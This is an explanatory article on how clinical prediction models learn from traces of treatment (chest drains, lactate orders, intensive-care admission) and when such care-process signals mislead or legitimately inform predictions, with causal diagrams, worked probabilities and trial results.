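This larger drop doesn't measure the model's dependence on lactate orders either. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. That measure tends to rise with prevalence, so the restricted test probably contained a larger share of septic patients, possibly because it left out people who never had a lactate test. Most of those people were probably easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Yang and colleagues warn about this change in patients and prevalence.

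Sepsis-3 may also date the onset too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. They would have started treatment 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the silent test, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. An alert at that point would come 3.6 hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

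The comparison is rough because studies date the Sepsis-3 onset in different ways and there are only eight cases. People reading a case description in a survey about sepsis are also likely to suspect it sooner than a doctor on a busy ward. Still, a model that predicts the label several hours ahead can give its warning after a doctor would want to treat the patient.

### Do the alerts speed up treatment?

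Evidence on how alerts affect care is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when their hospital used the original Epic model. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model was introduced.

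That reduction is hard to interpret because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff may have looked harder for it during the improvement campaign. If they recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if no additional patient survived.

Wong and colleagues cite stronger evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. In a randomised project, Tarabichi and colleagues tested a sepsis warning system in an emergency department and found that patients received antibiotics sooner. Randomisation makes it unlikely that a hospital-wide campaign or a difference in how ill the patients were explains the result. But the system alerted pharmacists as well as doctors, so the pharmacists' involvement may explain part of the benefit.

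Faster antibiotics don't prove that the alert came before the doctor suspected sepsis. Once a doctor suspects it, someone still has to order the drug, prepare it and give it to the patient. An alert triggered by a lactate order could speed up those steps. This would help patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, but not those whose sepsis nobody had noticed. To test whether an alert finds unnoticed cases, a trial would have to report results separately for patients who had no culture, lactate or antibiotic order when the alert went off.

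## What do causal diagrams show about treatment as a predictor?

A causal diagram shows variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Researchers use these diagrams to work out which associations in a dataset will still hold when the hospital or the treatment changes. Two simple diagrams cover most of the failures described so far. In one, treatment is only a clue to the disease, as a chest drain is to a pneumothorax. In the other, treatment also changes the outcome that the model predicts, such as death.

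### Treatment as a clue to the disease

A pneumothorax produces signs in the lung and also leads doctors to insert a drain:

signs in the lung ← pneumothorax → drain ← local practice

The signs and the drain both appear on the X-ray. The arrow to the signs depends on anatomy, which is much the same everywhere. The arrow to the drain exists only after treatment, and it varies with which patients the local doctors choose to treat and how soon.

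Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting error. Let *D* stand for pneumothorax, *S* for the signs and *T* for whether the film shows a drain. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that signs and treatment are independent given the disease, so that among patients with a pneumothorax (and among those without one) the signs don't help to predict who has a drain. Then

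log-odds of *D* = log[P(*D*) / P(not *D*)] + log[P(*S* | *D*) / P(*S* | not *D*)] + log[P(*T* | *D*) / P(*T* | not *D*)]

The three terms are the starting log-odds, the evidence from the signs and the evidence from treatment. In the invented set of 1,000 films, a drain is visible in 80% of films with pneumothorax and 10% of films without it. A drain therefore adds log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08, and the absence of a drain adds log(0.2 / 0.9) = −1.50. The starting log-odds are log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20, so an undrained film with uninformative signs has log-odds of −3.70. This is a probability of 2.4%, which matches the 20 cases among 830 undrained films.

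For the archive, 2.4% is the correct answer, because the missing drain is evidence that doctors found nothing to treat. Before treatment, every patient lacks a drain, with or without a pneumothorax. The last term should then be log(1 / 1) = 0, and the probability should be 10%. A model that still subtracts 1.50 gives odds that are 4.5 times too low:

| True probability before treatment | Model's prediction |
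|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 67% |

If a hospital flagged every patient with a predicted probability of at least 20%, an untreated patient would need a true probability of at least about 53% to be flagged. Better training on the archive would not help, because these predictions come from a model that has already learned the archive perfectly.

### Why the ranking can survive

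Subtracting 1.50 from every untreated patient's log-odds leaves their order unchanged, so the model's AUROC among these patients is the same as it would be without the error. The model is still miscalibrated for them. Recalibration could correct the error if it were constant.

A poor ranking among untreated patients must therefore have another cause. For example, the model may never have learned the signs of the disease, as in the invented rule that detects only drains. A constant error alone can't explain CheXNet's low AUROC on the emergency films, since none of them showed a drain.

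The constant error does harm the ranking when treated and untreated patients are on the same list. A drain adds 2.08 to the log-odds and its absence subtracts 1.50, a difference of 3.58, or a factor of 36 in the odds. An undrained patient ranks above a drained one only if the undrained patient's other signs favour pneumothorax more than 36 times as strongly as the drained patient's. An AUROC that compares undrained cases with all films without pneumothorax, drained or not, therefore reflects both this error and any weakness in reading the lung. To separate the two, evaluators need to compare undrained cases with undrained controls.

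The error is constant only if signs and treatment are independent given the disease, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that doctors drain 95% of large pneumothoraces but only 50% of small ones, and that 10% of patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, regardless of what their films show. The last term then depends on the signs. The absence of a drain adds log(0.05 / 0.9) = −2.89 when the signs suggest a large pneumothorax and log(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.59 when they suggest a small one. The more reliably doctors treat a group of patients, the more a missing treatment lowers the model's estimate for them. Before treatment, the model would therefore underestimate the probability of a pneumothorax most in patients with large ones, and could rank some of these patients below those with small ones, who need treatment less urgently.

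The sizes that Rudolph and colleagues recorded don't show this pattern, but they measured the drained cases only after treatment had begun.

### Why the clue changes between hospitals

The strength of the clue depends on the collection. The counts given earlier for three test sets produce these values:

| Test set | Drain visible, with pneumothorax | Drain visible, without | A drain adds | No drain adds |
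|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH films | 63% | 46% | 0.33 | −0.40 |
| Rudolph and colleagues, one-sided cases | 73% | 13% | 1.72 | −1.18 |
| Seah and colleagues, simple pneumothorax | 61% | 7% | 2.10 | −0.86 |

The NIH figures depend on rough drain labels, and researchers partly chose which films to include in these collections, so the differences don't reflect medical practice alone. Still, a model that learned the correct weight for drains in one collection would have the wrong weight for another, even though the disease looks the same in all of them.

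*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives a fuller diagram of this problem, separating the disease process, which usually can't be observed directly, from the records that a model receives. Staff decide what to record and when, and those decisions depend on the site, meaning both the place and the time. Predictions based on the records can therefore depend on the site too. A powerful model may learn the clinical significance of a film coming from a particular machine or a laboratory test being run at the weekend. Because the site includes the time, a model can also fail in the hospital where it was trained after practice there changes.

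The paper proposes splitting the task between two models. A process model, retrained at each site, would estimate the patient's underlying condition from local records. A disease model would make the prediction from those estimates alone and could be shared between hospitals. In one study the paper cites, a system that read three-dimensional scans of the retina made wrong referral decisions in 5.5% of cases on its original type of scanner and 46% on another type. After the researchers retrained only the part that outlined the layers of tissue, the error rate on the new scanner fell to 3%.

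That study was about scanners, not treatment, and its researchers knew which tissue layers to label. The equivalent for pneumothorax might be a process model that outlines the edge of the lung and leaves out any tubes. An equivalent for sepsis is harder to identify, because no simple outline represents the patient's condition.

### Predictions that would not change if the drain were erased

Another approach is to require that the drain make no difference to the prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this requirement a precise form. Let *X*(*z*) be the input that would have been observed if some irrelevant feature had taken the value *z*, with everything else the same. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

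*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′. For a pneumothorax detector, this means the same score for a film with the tube visible and an otherwise identical film without it.

Hospitals don't have such pairs of films, so Veitch and colleagues derived a condition that ordinary data can test. The condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes its appearance on an X-ray, an invariant predictor's scores must be independent of the irrelevant feature among cases with the same label. Among films with pneumothorax, those that show a drain should have the same distribution of scores as those that don't, and the same should hold among films without pneumothorax.

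Requiring the same distribution of scores for all drained and all undrained films would be a mistake. In the invented set, 47% of drained films and 2.4% of undrained films show a pneumothorax. A perfect detector would give high scores to exactly the films with a pneumothorax, so it would fail this stricter test even without using the drain.

Passing the correct test doesn't prove invariance. The test compares whole groups, so increases in some patients' scores could cancel decreases in others'. Veitch and colleagues consider this limitation unavoidable without data on both versions of the same case.

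They also proved that, among all invariant predictors, the one with the lowest error in the training data has the lowest error in any new setting where only the non-causal association between the feature and the label has changed. This holds if the label is equally common in both settings.

This theory only partly applies to chest drains. The proof assumes that the feature and the label are associated because they share a cause or because of how the data were selected, but a pneumothorax is the reason for the drain. The conclusion still holds in the simple diagram above, because a predictor that ignores the drain uses only the starting log-odds and the signs, which give the correct probability before treatment if the prevalence is the same.

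However, the test can be misleading if doctors mostly drain large pneumothoraces. Drained cases should then score higher because their signs are clearer, and a developer who forced drained and undrained cases to score the same would penalise the model for correctly detecting those signs.

"Without the drain" can mean two things. It can mean that an image editor erased the tube and left the lung as it is, or that the doctor never inserted the tube. In the second case the lung itself might look different, because the drain lets it re-expand. A detector should ignore the tube but respond to the change in the lung, so its score should be invariant to the visible tube, not to the treatment as a whole.

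### Treatment that changes the outcome

When a model predicts death or another later event, treatment can affect the label itself. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the project's systems, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

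The rule was true of the data. Doctors usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than among pneumonia patients in general. A diagram of the case has two paths from asthma to death:

asthma → intensive care → death

asthma → death

Asthma raises the risk along the direct path and lowers it along the path through intensive care. The model learned only the combined effect. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that had kept earlier patients like them alive.

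The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but the team could see the weight for asthma and change it. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

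Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom (10.86%) had died. The model adds together a separate curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each contribution. Its AUROC was 0.857, the highest of the five methods compared. It again associated asthma with a lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with these last two conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they hadn't confirmed it.

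The model also predicted a lower risk for patients who had no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, which rises in kidney failure, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy. The missing test is a care-process signal of the first kind, a clue to the patient's condition, and doesn't itself protect the patient.

Caruana and colleagues proposed fixing the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that this treats only a symptom. The original researchers had data on how patients fared with usual hospital care, but they wanted to know how patients would fare at home. They stated their assumption that low-risk patients would fare similarly in both settings, but it failed for patients with asthma. Redrawing the curve can make asthma raise the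 predicted risk, but the data don't show how large the increase should be.

### Why deleting the treatment column is not enough

Leaving treatment out of the inputs would not have fixed the pneumonia model, because none of the 46 features in the data recorded admission to intensive care. Treatment affected the model by preventing deaths that would otherwise have appeared in the data.

The risk under usual care, P(*Y* | *X*), is the share of patients with features *X* who have the outcome *Y* when doctors treat them as usual. The risk if untreated, P(*Y* | *X*, do(*T* = 0)), is the share who would have it if nobody received the treatment. The "do" means that someone sets the treatment for every patient. The risk if untreated therefore differs from P(*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0), which describes only the patients whom doctors left untreated.

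A hypothetical example shows how much death rates with and without treatment can differ. Suppose 1,000 patients have both asthma and pneumonia. Of these, 900 look severely ill and go to intensive care, where 45 die. Without intensive care, 300 of the 900 would have died. The other 100 look well and stay on an ordinary ward, where 10 die. Of another 1,000 patients who have pneumonia but not asthma, none goes to intensive care and 120 die.

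| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under usual care, P(*Y* \| *X*) | 5.5% | 12% |
| Risk among the untreated, P(*Y* \| *X*, *T* = 0) | 10% | 12% |
| Risk if nobody were treated, P(*Y* \| *X*, do(*T* = 0)) | 31% | 12% |

A model without a treatment column estimates the top row, because it averages over the treatments that patients received. If developers keep the column and set it to "no intensive care" for each new patient, they get the middle row. Training only on untreated patients also gives the middle row, because the untreated asthma patients were the ones who looked well. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) warns against this last remedy for the same reason.

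Both estimates rank asthma patients as safer than the others, although asthma patients would be at much greater risk without intensive care. In this diagram, treatment can therefore reverse the ranking as well as shift the probabilities. Researchers sometimes call this problem confounding by medical intervention.

Deleting the treatment column works better when treatment is only a clue to the condition and doesn't affect the label. For example, if the label is a pneumothorax that was present before anyone placed a drain, a model that receives only the signs estimates the correct probability. Developers still have to remove every other trace of the drain and use signs recorded before treatment changed them.

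The risk under usual care is the right quantity for some purposes. A hospital estimating how many beds it will need should include the effects of normal treatment. Commenting on psychiatry in *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) rejected the claim that non-causal prediction models are futile at best and harmful at worst. They point out that these models are meant to predict an outcome, not to establish what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. This defence is fair, but it doesn't cover a doctor who reads the score as the patient's risk if treatment is withheld.

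### Estimating the risk without treatment

Such misreadings are easy to make because published risks often don't state what they assume about treatment. In a 2020 paper, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguished four meanings of "risk" for patients who may start treatment later. They illustrated them with 2,045 Dutch patients who had begun dialysis for kidney failure, 749 of whom later received a transplant. These are the ten-year estimates for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis:

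| Event | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Death, with transplants continuing as usual | 43% |
| Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |

Each figure estimates something different for the same patient. Only the last shows what to expect without a transplant, so it is the relevant one for deciding whether to offer one. The other three also become inaccurate if transplant policy changes. Yet van Geloven and colleagues found that the papers describing five of 16 published models of death on dialysis didn't mention how transplants were handled.

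The same ambiguity affects QRISK3, a tool for predicting heart attacks and strokes. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins, but ignored statins that people started during the following ten years. Its predictions are therefore lower than the risk without statins, and a doctor who uses these predictions to decide who should take statins may treat too few people. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) uses its title term for treatment that starts after the prediction but before the outcome. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease in New Zealand, acknowledges that it used the risk under usual care as a stand-in for the risk without intervention, although many patients had started treatment.

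To estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records, researchers need three assumptions:

- **Exchangeability.** The data include everything that influenced the choice of treatment and also helps to predict the outcome. In the asthma example, they would have to record how ill each patient looked.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Recording how ill patients looked would not be enough in the example, because every severely ill asthma patient went to intensive care, and the data can't show what would have happened to them elsewhere.
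- **Consistency.** A patient who went untreated had the same outcome as they would have had if someone had assigned them to no treatment. This could fail if people behaved differently on learning that no treatment was available.

Researchers can partly check positivity by looking for groups in which everyone received treatment. They can't confirm exchangeability from the data, so they have to ask the clinicians how they made their decisions. The pneumonia project was an extreme case of positivity failing. Its patients were all in hospital, so researchers couldn't use its data to estimate the risk of sending patients home.

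When the assumptions hold, several methods can estimate the untreated risk. One follows each patient until treatment starts and gives extra weight to patients who remained untreated even though their condition made treatment likely. A patient who had a 25% chance of still being untreated counts as four people, because that patient also represents three similar patients who received treatment. The weights must use measurements taken during follow-up, because doctors respond to changes in a patient's condition.

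The range of 59–62% in the dialysis study comes from four methods. Two assumed that only age and type of dialysis affected who received a transplant. The other two also adjusted for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, which made little difference. But doctors may have chosen fitter patients for transplants using information that none of the methods included. If so, the people left on dialysis were sicker, and the estimates are too high. The study was meant as an illustration and not for use in clinics.

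Schulam and Saria tested how much the treatment policy in the training data matters. They simulated a health measurement over 24 hours, in which treatment raised the measurement for two hours. At hour 12, each model had to predict which patients would fall below a danger level if untreated. An ordinary model learned what usually happened next, including the effects of later treatments. A counterfactual model had the same form, but its training separated those effects from the patient's own course. The team trained both under three treatment policies and tested them on the same patients:

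| Policy in the training data | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| A, assumptions hold | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B, assumptions hold | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C, assumptions fail | 0.806 | 0.829 |

From policy A to policy B, the ordinary model's score for the same patient changed by an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the counterfactual model's changed by 0.001. From policy A to policy C, the counterfactual model's score changed by 0.128. Its ranking of patients also changed more than the ordinary model's, although its AUROC remained higher.

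Both models had an advantage in the simulation because they had the same mathematical structure as the process that generated the data. The simulation also provided each patient's true untreated outcome, which no hospital can observe. When Schulam and Saria applied the method to kidney measurements from 428 intensive-care patients, they could compare its forecasts with what happened under the treatment given, but could not measure how accurate its predictions were for treatments that patients didn't receive.

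Sperrin and colleagues favour a more practical option, taking the effect of a treatment from outside sources such as clinical trials and using it to adjust an ordinary model. Because randomised trials assign treatment by chance, researchers do not need to know why doctors treated particular patients. The adjustment still assumes that the trial effect applies to the model's patients, and *Making predictions under interventions* cautions that results from tightly controlled trials may not apply in everyday care.

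### When the model itself changes treatment

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model becomes one of the causes of treatment. As a result, the more effectively the model and the treatment it prompts prevent bad outcomes, the faster the model's accuracy seems to decline, as Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019).

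Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of dying without treatment, and doctors treat them all because their threshold is 30%. If the treatment halves the risk, 20 die, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If a developer retrains it on the new data, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients. Doctors who follow the same threshold would then stop treating them, and deaths would return to 40 in every 100. Lenert and colleagues therefore warn that retraining may not be the best response, and recommend including the treatment in the model.

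The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy at the end of life because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

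As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow tumours, 100 have fast tumours, and all receive radiotherapy at first. Sixty patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours would still survive six months, but only 20 with fast tumours would.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
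| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

The formal proof applies when there is a single yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. In simulations of this case, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1 after the models were introduced, even when treatment effects did not differ strongly between the two groups. They have not extended the proof to the usual situation, in which doctors already treat some patients and not others.

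Conversely, if nobody previously received treatment and doctors start giving an effective one to high-risk patients, the AUROC falls because the treatment is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility offers a new way to interpret results such as the low AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. They did not test this explanation, which would require staff to have prevented cases of sepsis by acting on the scores.

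Calibration is more sensitive to such changes. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% of them survive once the hospital uses it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that changes treatment can stay perfectly calibrated only if the change does not affect outcomes. Poor calibration after a model is introduced may therefore mean that it is saving lives or that it is causing deaths, and the hospital has to look at outcomes to find out which.

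Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model trained on past patients predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital only gives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't receive it and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts even lower chances of survival for later transplant patients. The new data contain no similar patients who received ECMO, so positivity has failed, and the hospital can no longer learn from its own records whether ECMO would have helped.

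Comparing patient outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model could reveal harm, but other changes in care over the same period may obscure it. The best test, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is to randomly choose which clinicians have access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes.

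## When is a trace of treatment a legitimate input?

Clinicians notice things that laboratory tests don't measure, such as a slight change in a patient's colour or alertness. Their orders, prescriptions and notes reflect some of what they notice, so a model that excludes them loses information about how ill the patient is. Whether a developer should use this information depends on what the prediction is for.

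### How much do clinicians' actions reveal?

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing and the results of laboratory tests predicted whether patients would be alive about three years later. They used records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common tests, one model received the result and any flag marking it as abnormal, and another received the hour and weekday of the test. Both also received the patient's age, sex and race. If the patient had taken the same test before, each model received the same details for the earlier test, and the timing model also received the interval between the two tests.

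For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival. Tested patients were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests ordered at routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive. The team could compare pairs of consecutive tests for 210 types. For 174 of these, the timing or the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of those 174 (68%).

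For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived. At 4 pm, survival was 93.0% among patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order this test at 4 am unless a patient is ill. Many early-morning tests are done on people already in hospital, but this explained only part of the association between test time and survival.

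The study compared each test's timing with that test's own result, so it doesn't show that timing predicts better than all of a patient's results combined. For 127 of the 210 types of test, the best model used both timing and result. Agniel and colleagues concluded that health records are unsuitable for many research questions if analysts ignore how care produced the data, but that explicitly modelling the care process can improve predictions. They cautioned that a model built this way might work only at the two hospitals.

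Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, left out test results altogether. They used 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals. Their network received demographic and admission details and a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first calendar day, such as tests, scans and drugs. It received no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared its AUROCs with the best published scores of models that used full records from two hospitals:

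| Outcome | Charges and admission details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The team concluded that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model has to score higher before it can guide decisions about individual patients.

The difference between the scores is larger than it looks. For death in hospital, the full-record model ranked 5% of pairs of patients the wrong way round, and the charges model 11%. Some of that gap may be because the charges model covered less time. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, it had only half an hour of data, while the full-record model had 24 hours. The two models were also tested on different patients. A model can score well using only clinicians' actions, but this doesn't prove that full-record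 models depend on them, since vital signs and test results may contain much of the same information.

### Which uses are proper?

A trace of treatment is a legitimate input if it will exist when the model is used for the patients who matter, and if the prediction is meant to take existing care into account.

| Use | Does the trace exist at the point of use? | Proper input? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding past cases for research | Yes, the record is complete | Yes |
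| Forecasting deaths or bed demand under usual care | Yes, for care given so far | Yes |
| Following a patient who already has a drain | Yes, for every patient | Yes |
| Sorting unread X-rays by urgency | Not for untreated patients, who are the most urgent | No, as evidence of disease |
| Screening for undiagnosed disease | Not for patients whose disease nobody has found | No |
| Warning of an illness before anyone suspects it | No | No |

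A researcher looking for every pneumothorax a hospital treated last year can use drain records, because no patient's care depends on the search. Insurance claims often lack test results, but Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer something about them from the timing of tests. If a doctor repeated a test soon after the first, the first result was probably abnormal.

The main risk is a skewed sample, because a study that selects patients by how much treatment they received will include too many very ill people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in the fourth class of a standard health scale had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

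**Forecasting.** A hospital planning its beds needs to know patients' risk under usual care, so its model should use the treatment they are receiving. Billing data can be enough. A model in *Application of machine learning approaches to administrative claims data* predicted death within 30 days among Medicare patients with an AUROC of 0.88. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models like theirs for staffing and planning. If 200 patients each have a 15% chance of staying more than a week, the hospital should expect about 30 long stays, and it doesn't matter that doctors could already have guessed which patients will have them.

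Such a forecast can still go wrong when practice changes. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in every new patient, a model that predicts a higher risk of death whenever lactate is ordered will predict too many deaths. Forecasts based on past care are also a poor measure of need. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that algorithms can be inequitable when they estimate need from records shaped by unequal access to care.

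During follow-up, a patient's existing drain can be a source of evidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of reviewers who assess recovery three days after pancreatic surgery, using the volume and appearance of the drained fluid along with laboratory results.

After treating a pneumothorax with a drain, clinicians need to know whether the lung has re-expanded. All of these patients have a drain, so its presence can't distinguish those who have recovered from those who haven't. In the invented set of 1,000 films, 90 of the 170 films with a drain show no pneumothorax, but a model that detects only drains would give all 170 the same score. Developers of a follow-up tool should therefore test it only on patients with drains.

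**Triage, screening and early warning** are meant to find patients whom nobody has treated yet, so these patients have no trace of treatment for a model to use. A blood-pressure prescription can't reveal hypertension that no doctor has noticed, and Epic's first sepsis model did no better than chance before clinicians placed the first relevant order.

If a triage tool detected the pneumothorax and the drain separately, it could still use the drain to move films with both down the list, since the team already knows about those patients. It would need a safeguard for drained patients who get worse, for example because the tube is blocked.

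### Who already knows?

Whether an input is useful depends on who will use the prediction. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of an order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. A model may learn that patients with this order are more likely to have had a heart attack. That could help a manager planning cardiology beds, but it wouldn't help the doctor who ordered the test, who already suspects a heart attack.

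The alert can also mislead the doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to look for the cause of the alert, without realizing that the prediction reflects only their own earlier suspicion.

An alert based on one clinician's concern can still inform a colleague. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the idea behind the CONCERN early warning system, notes that nurses document their concerns throughout the record but other staff rarely view them. CONCERN uses patterns such as how often and when nurses record observations, and shows the whole team a green, yellow or red symbol for each patient.

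Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to show the symbol or to continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays:

| | CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths counted | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
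| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN.

That figure may overstate the benefit, because the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient was moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the death wasn't counted, and CONCERN increased unexpected transfers. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. They had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths, so the extra transfers probably don't explain the whole difference.

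The trial is good evidence against a ban on care-process signals, but it doesn't show that CONCERN can find patients nobody is worried about. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. The trial also had no comparison group with a similar display based on vital signs, so some of the benefit may have come from the display itself.

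### Hospitals with different habits

Staff in different hospitals measure patients at different times and for different reasons, so a pattern that signals danger in one may be routine in another. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this with models that used the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. One model used patients' measurements and their trends. A second also used how often and when staff took the measurements. Pike trained both on 7,762 patients from a Boston hospital:

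| Test patients | AUROC, measurements and trends | AUROC, with timing and frequency added |
|---|---|---|
| 21,682 later patients at the same hospital | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals | 0.819 | 0.818 |

The extra information helped slightly at the original hospital but gave no clear benefit at the others. When Pike weighted the other hospitals equally, the extra information made the predicted probabilities slightly worse.

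Results were better when Pike trained on patients from many hospitals. The timing and frequency of measurements then improved predictions both at hospitals left out of the training and in Boston, even with only 7,762 training patients. This suggests that a model can learn which patterns hold across hospitals if its training data is varied enough. But the two collections also differ in their patients and in how they define some variables, so variety may not be the only reason.

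Habits can also change over time within one hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) studies bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins). It concludes that a missing measurement can be valuable for predicting a patient's outcome, since staff measure very ill patients more often. But it warns that new practices or policies can change the link between missing measurements and outcomes, which could make a model that relies on it less accurate.

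### What is lost by removing treatment data?

Removing every trace of treatment can make very ill patients look well. Suppose two patients have a blood oxygen level of 95%, one breathing ordinary air and the other receiving a high flow of oxygen. The second patient is much sicker, but a model given only the oxygen level can't tell them apart.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, estimated what nurses' activity adds to vital signs. They used data from 63,285 intensive-care patients to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead:

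| Information used | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard warning score | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

A hospital that discarded the nurses' activity would go from the last row to the first, and its share of correct alerts would fall by more than half. Some of the improvement may come from training, because the team trained the combined model on data from these hospitals, while the warning score uses fixed points for each vital sign. Nurses also watch patients more closely when they know the patients are very ill, so the gain could be smaller for patients no one is worried about yet.

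Ideally, a developer would keep the information about the patient's body and remove the information about clinicians' decisions. Shahin and colleagues prove that records alone don't generally allow this separation. Suppose doctors measure lactate in 200 of 1,000 patients. Among the other 800, there might be nobody with a high level, or there might be 50 people whose doctors missed it. The lactate records would be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them how much of the model's accuracy comes from lactate itself and how much from the doctors' skill in choosing whom to test.

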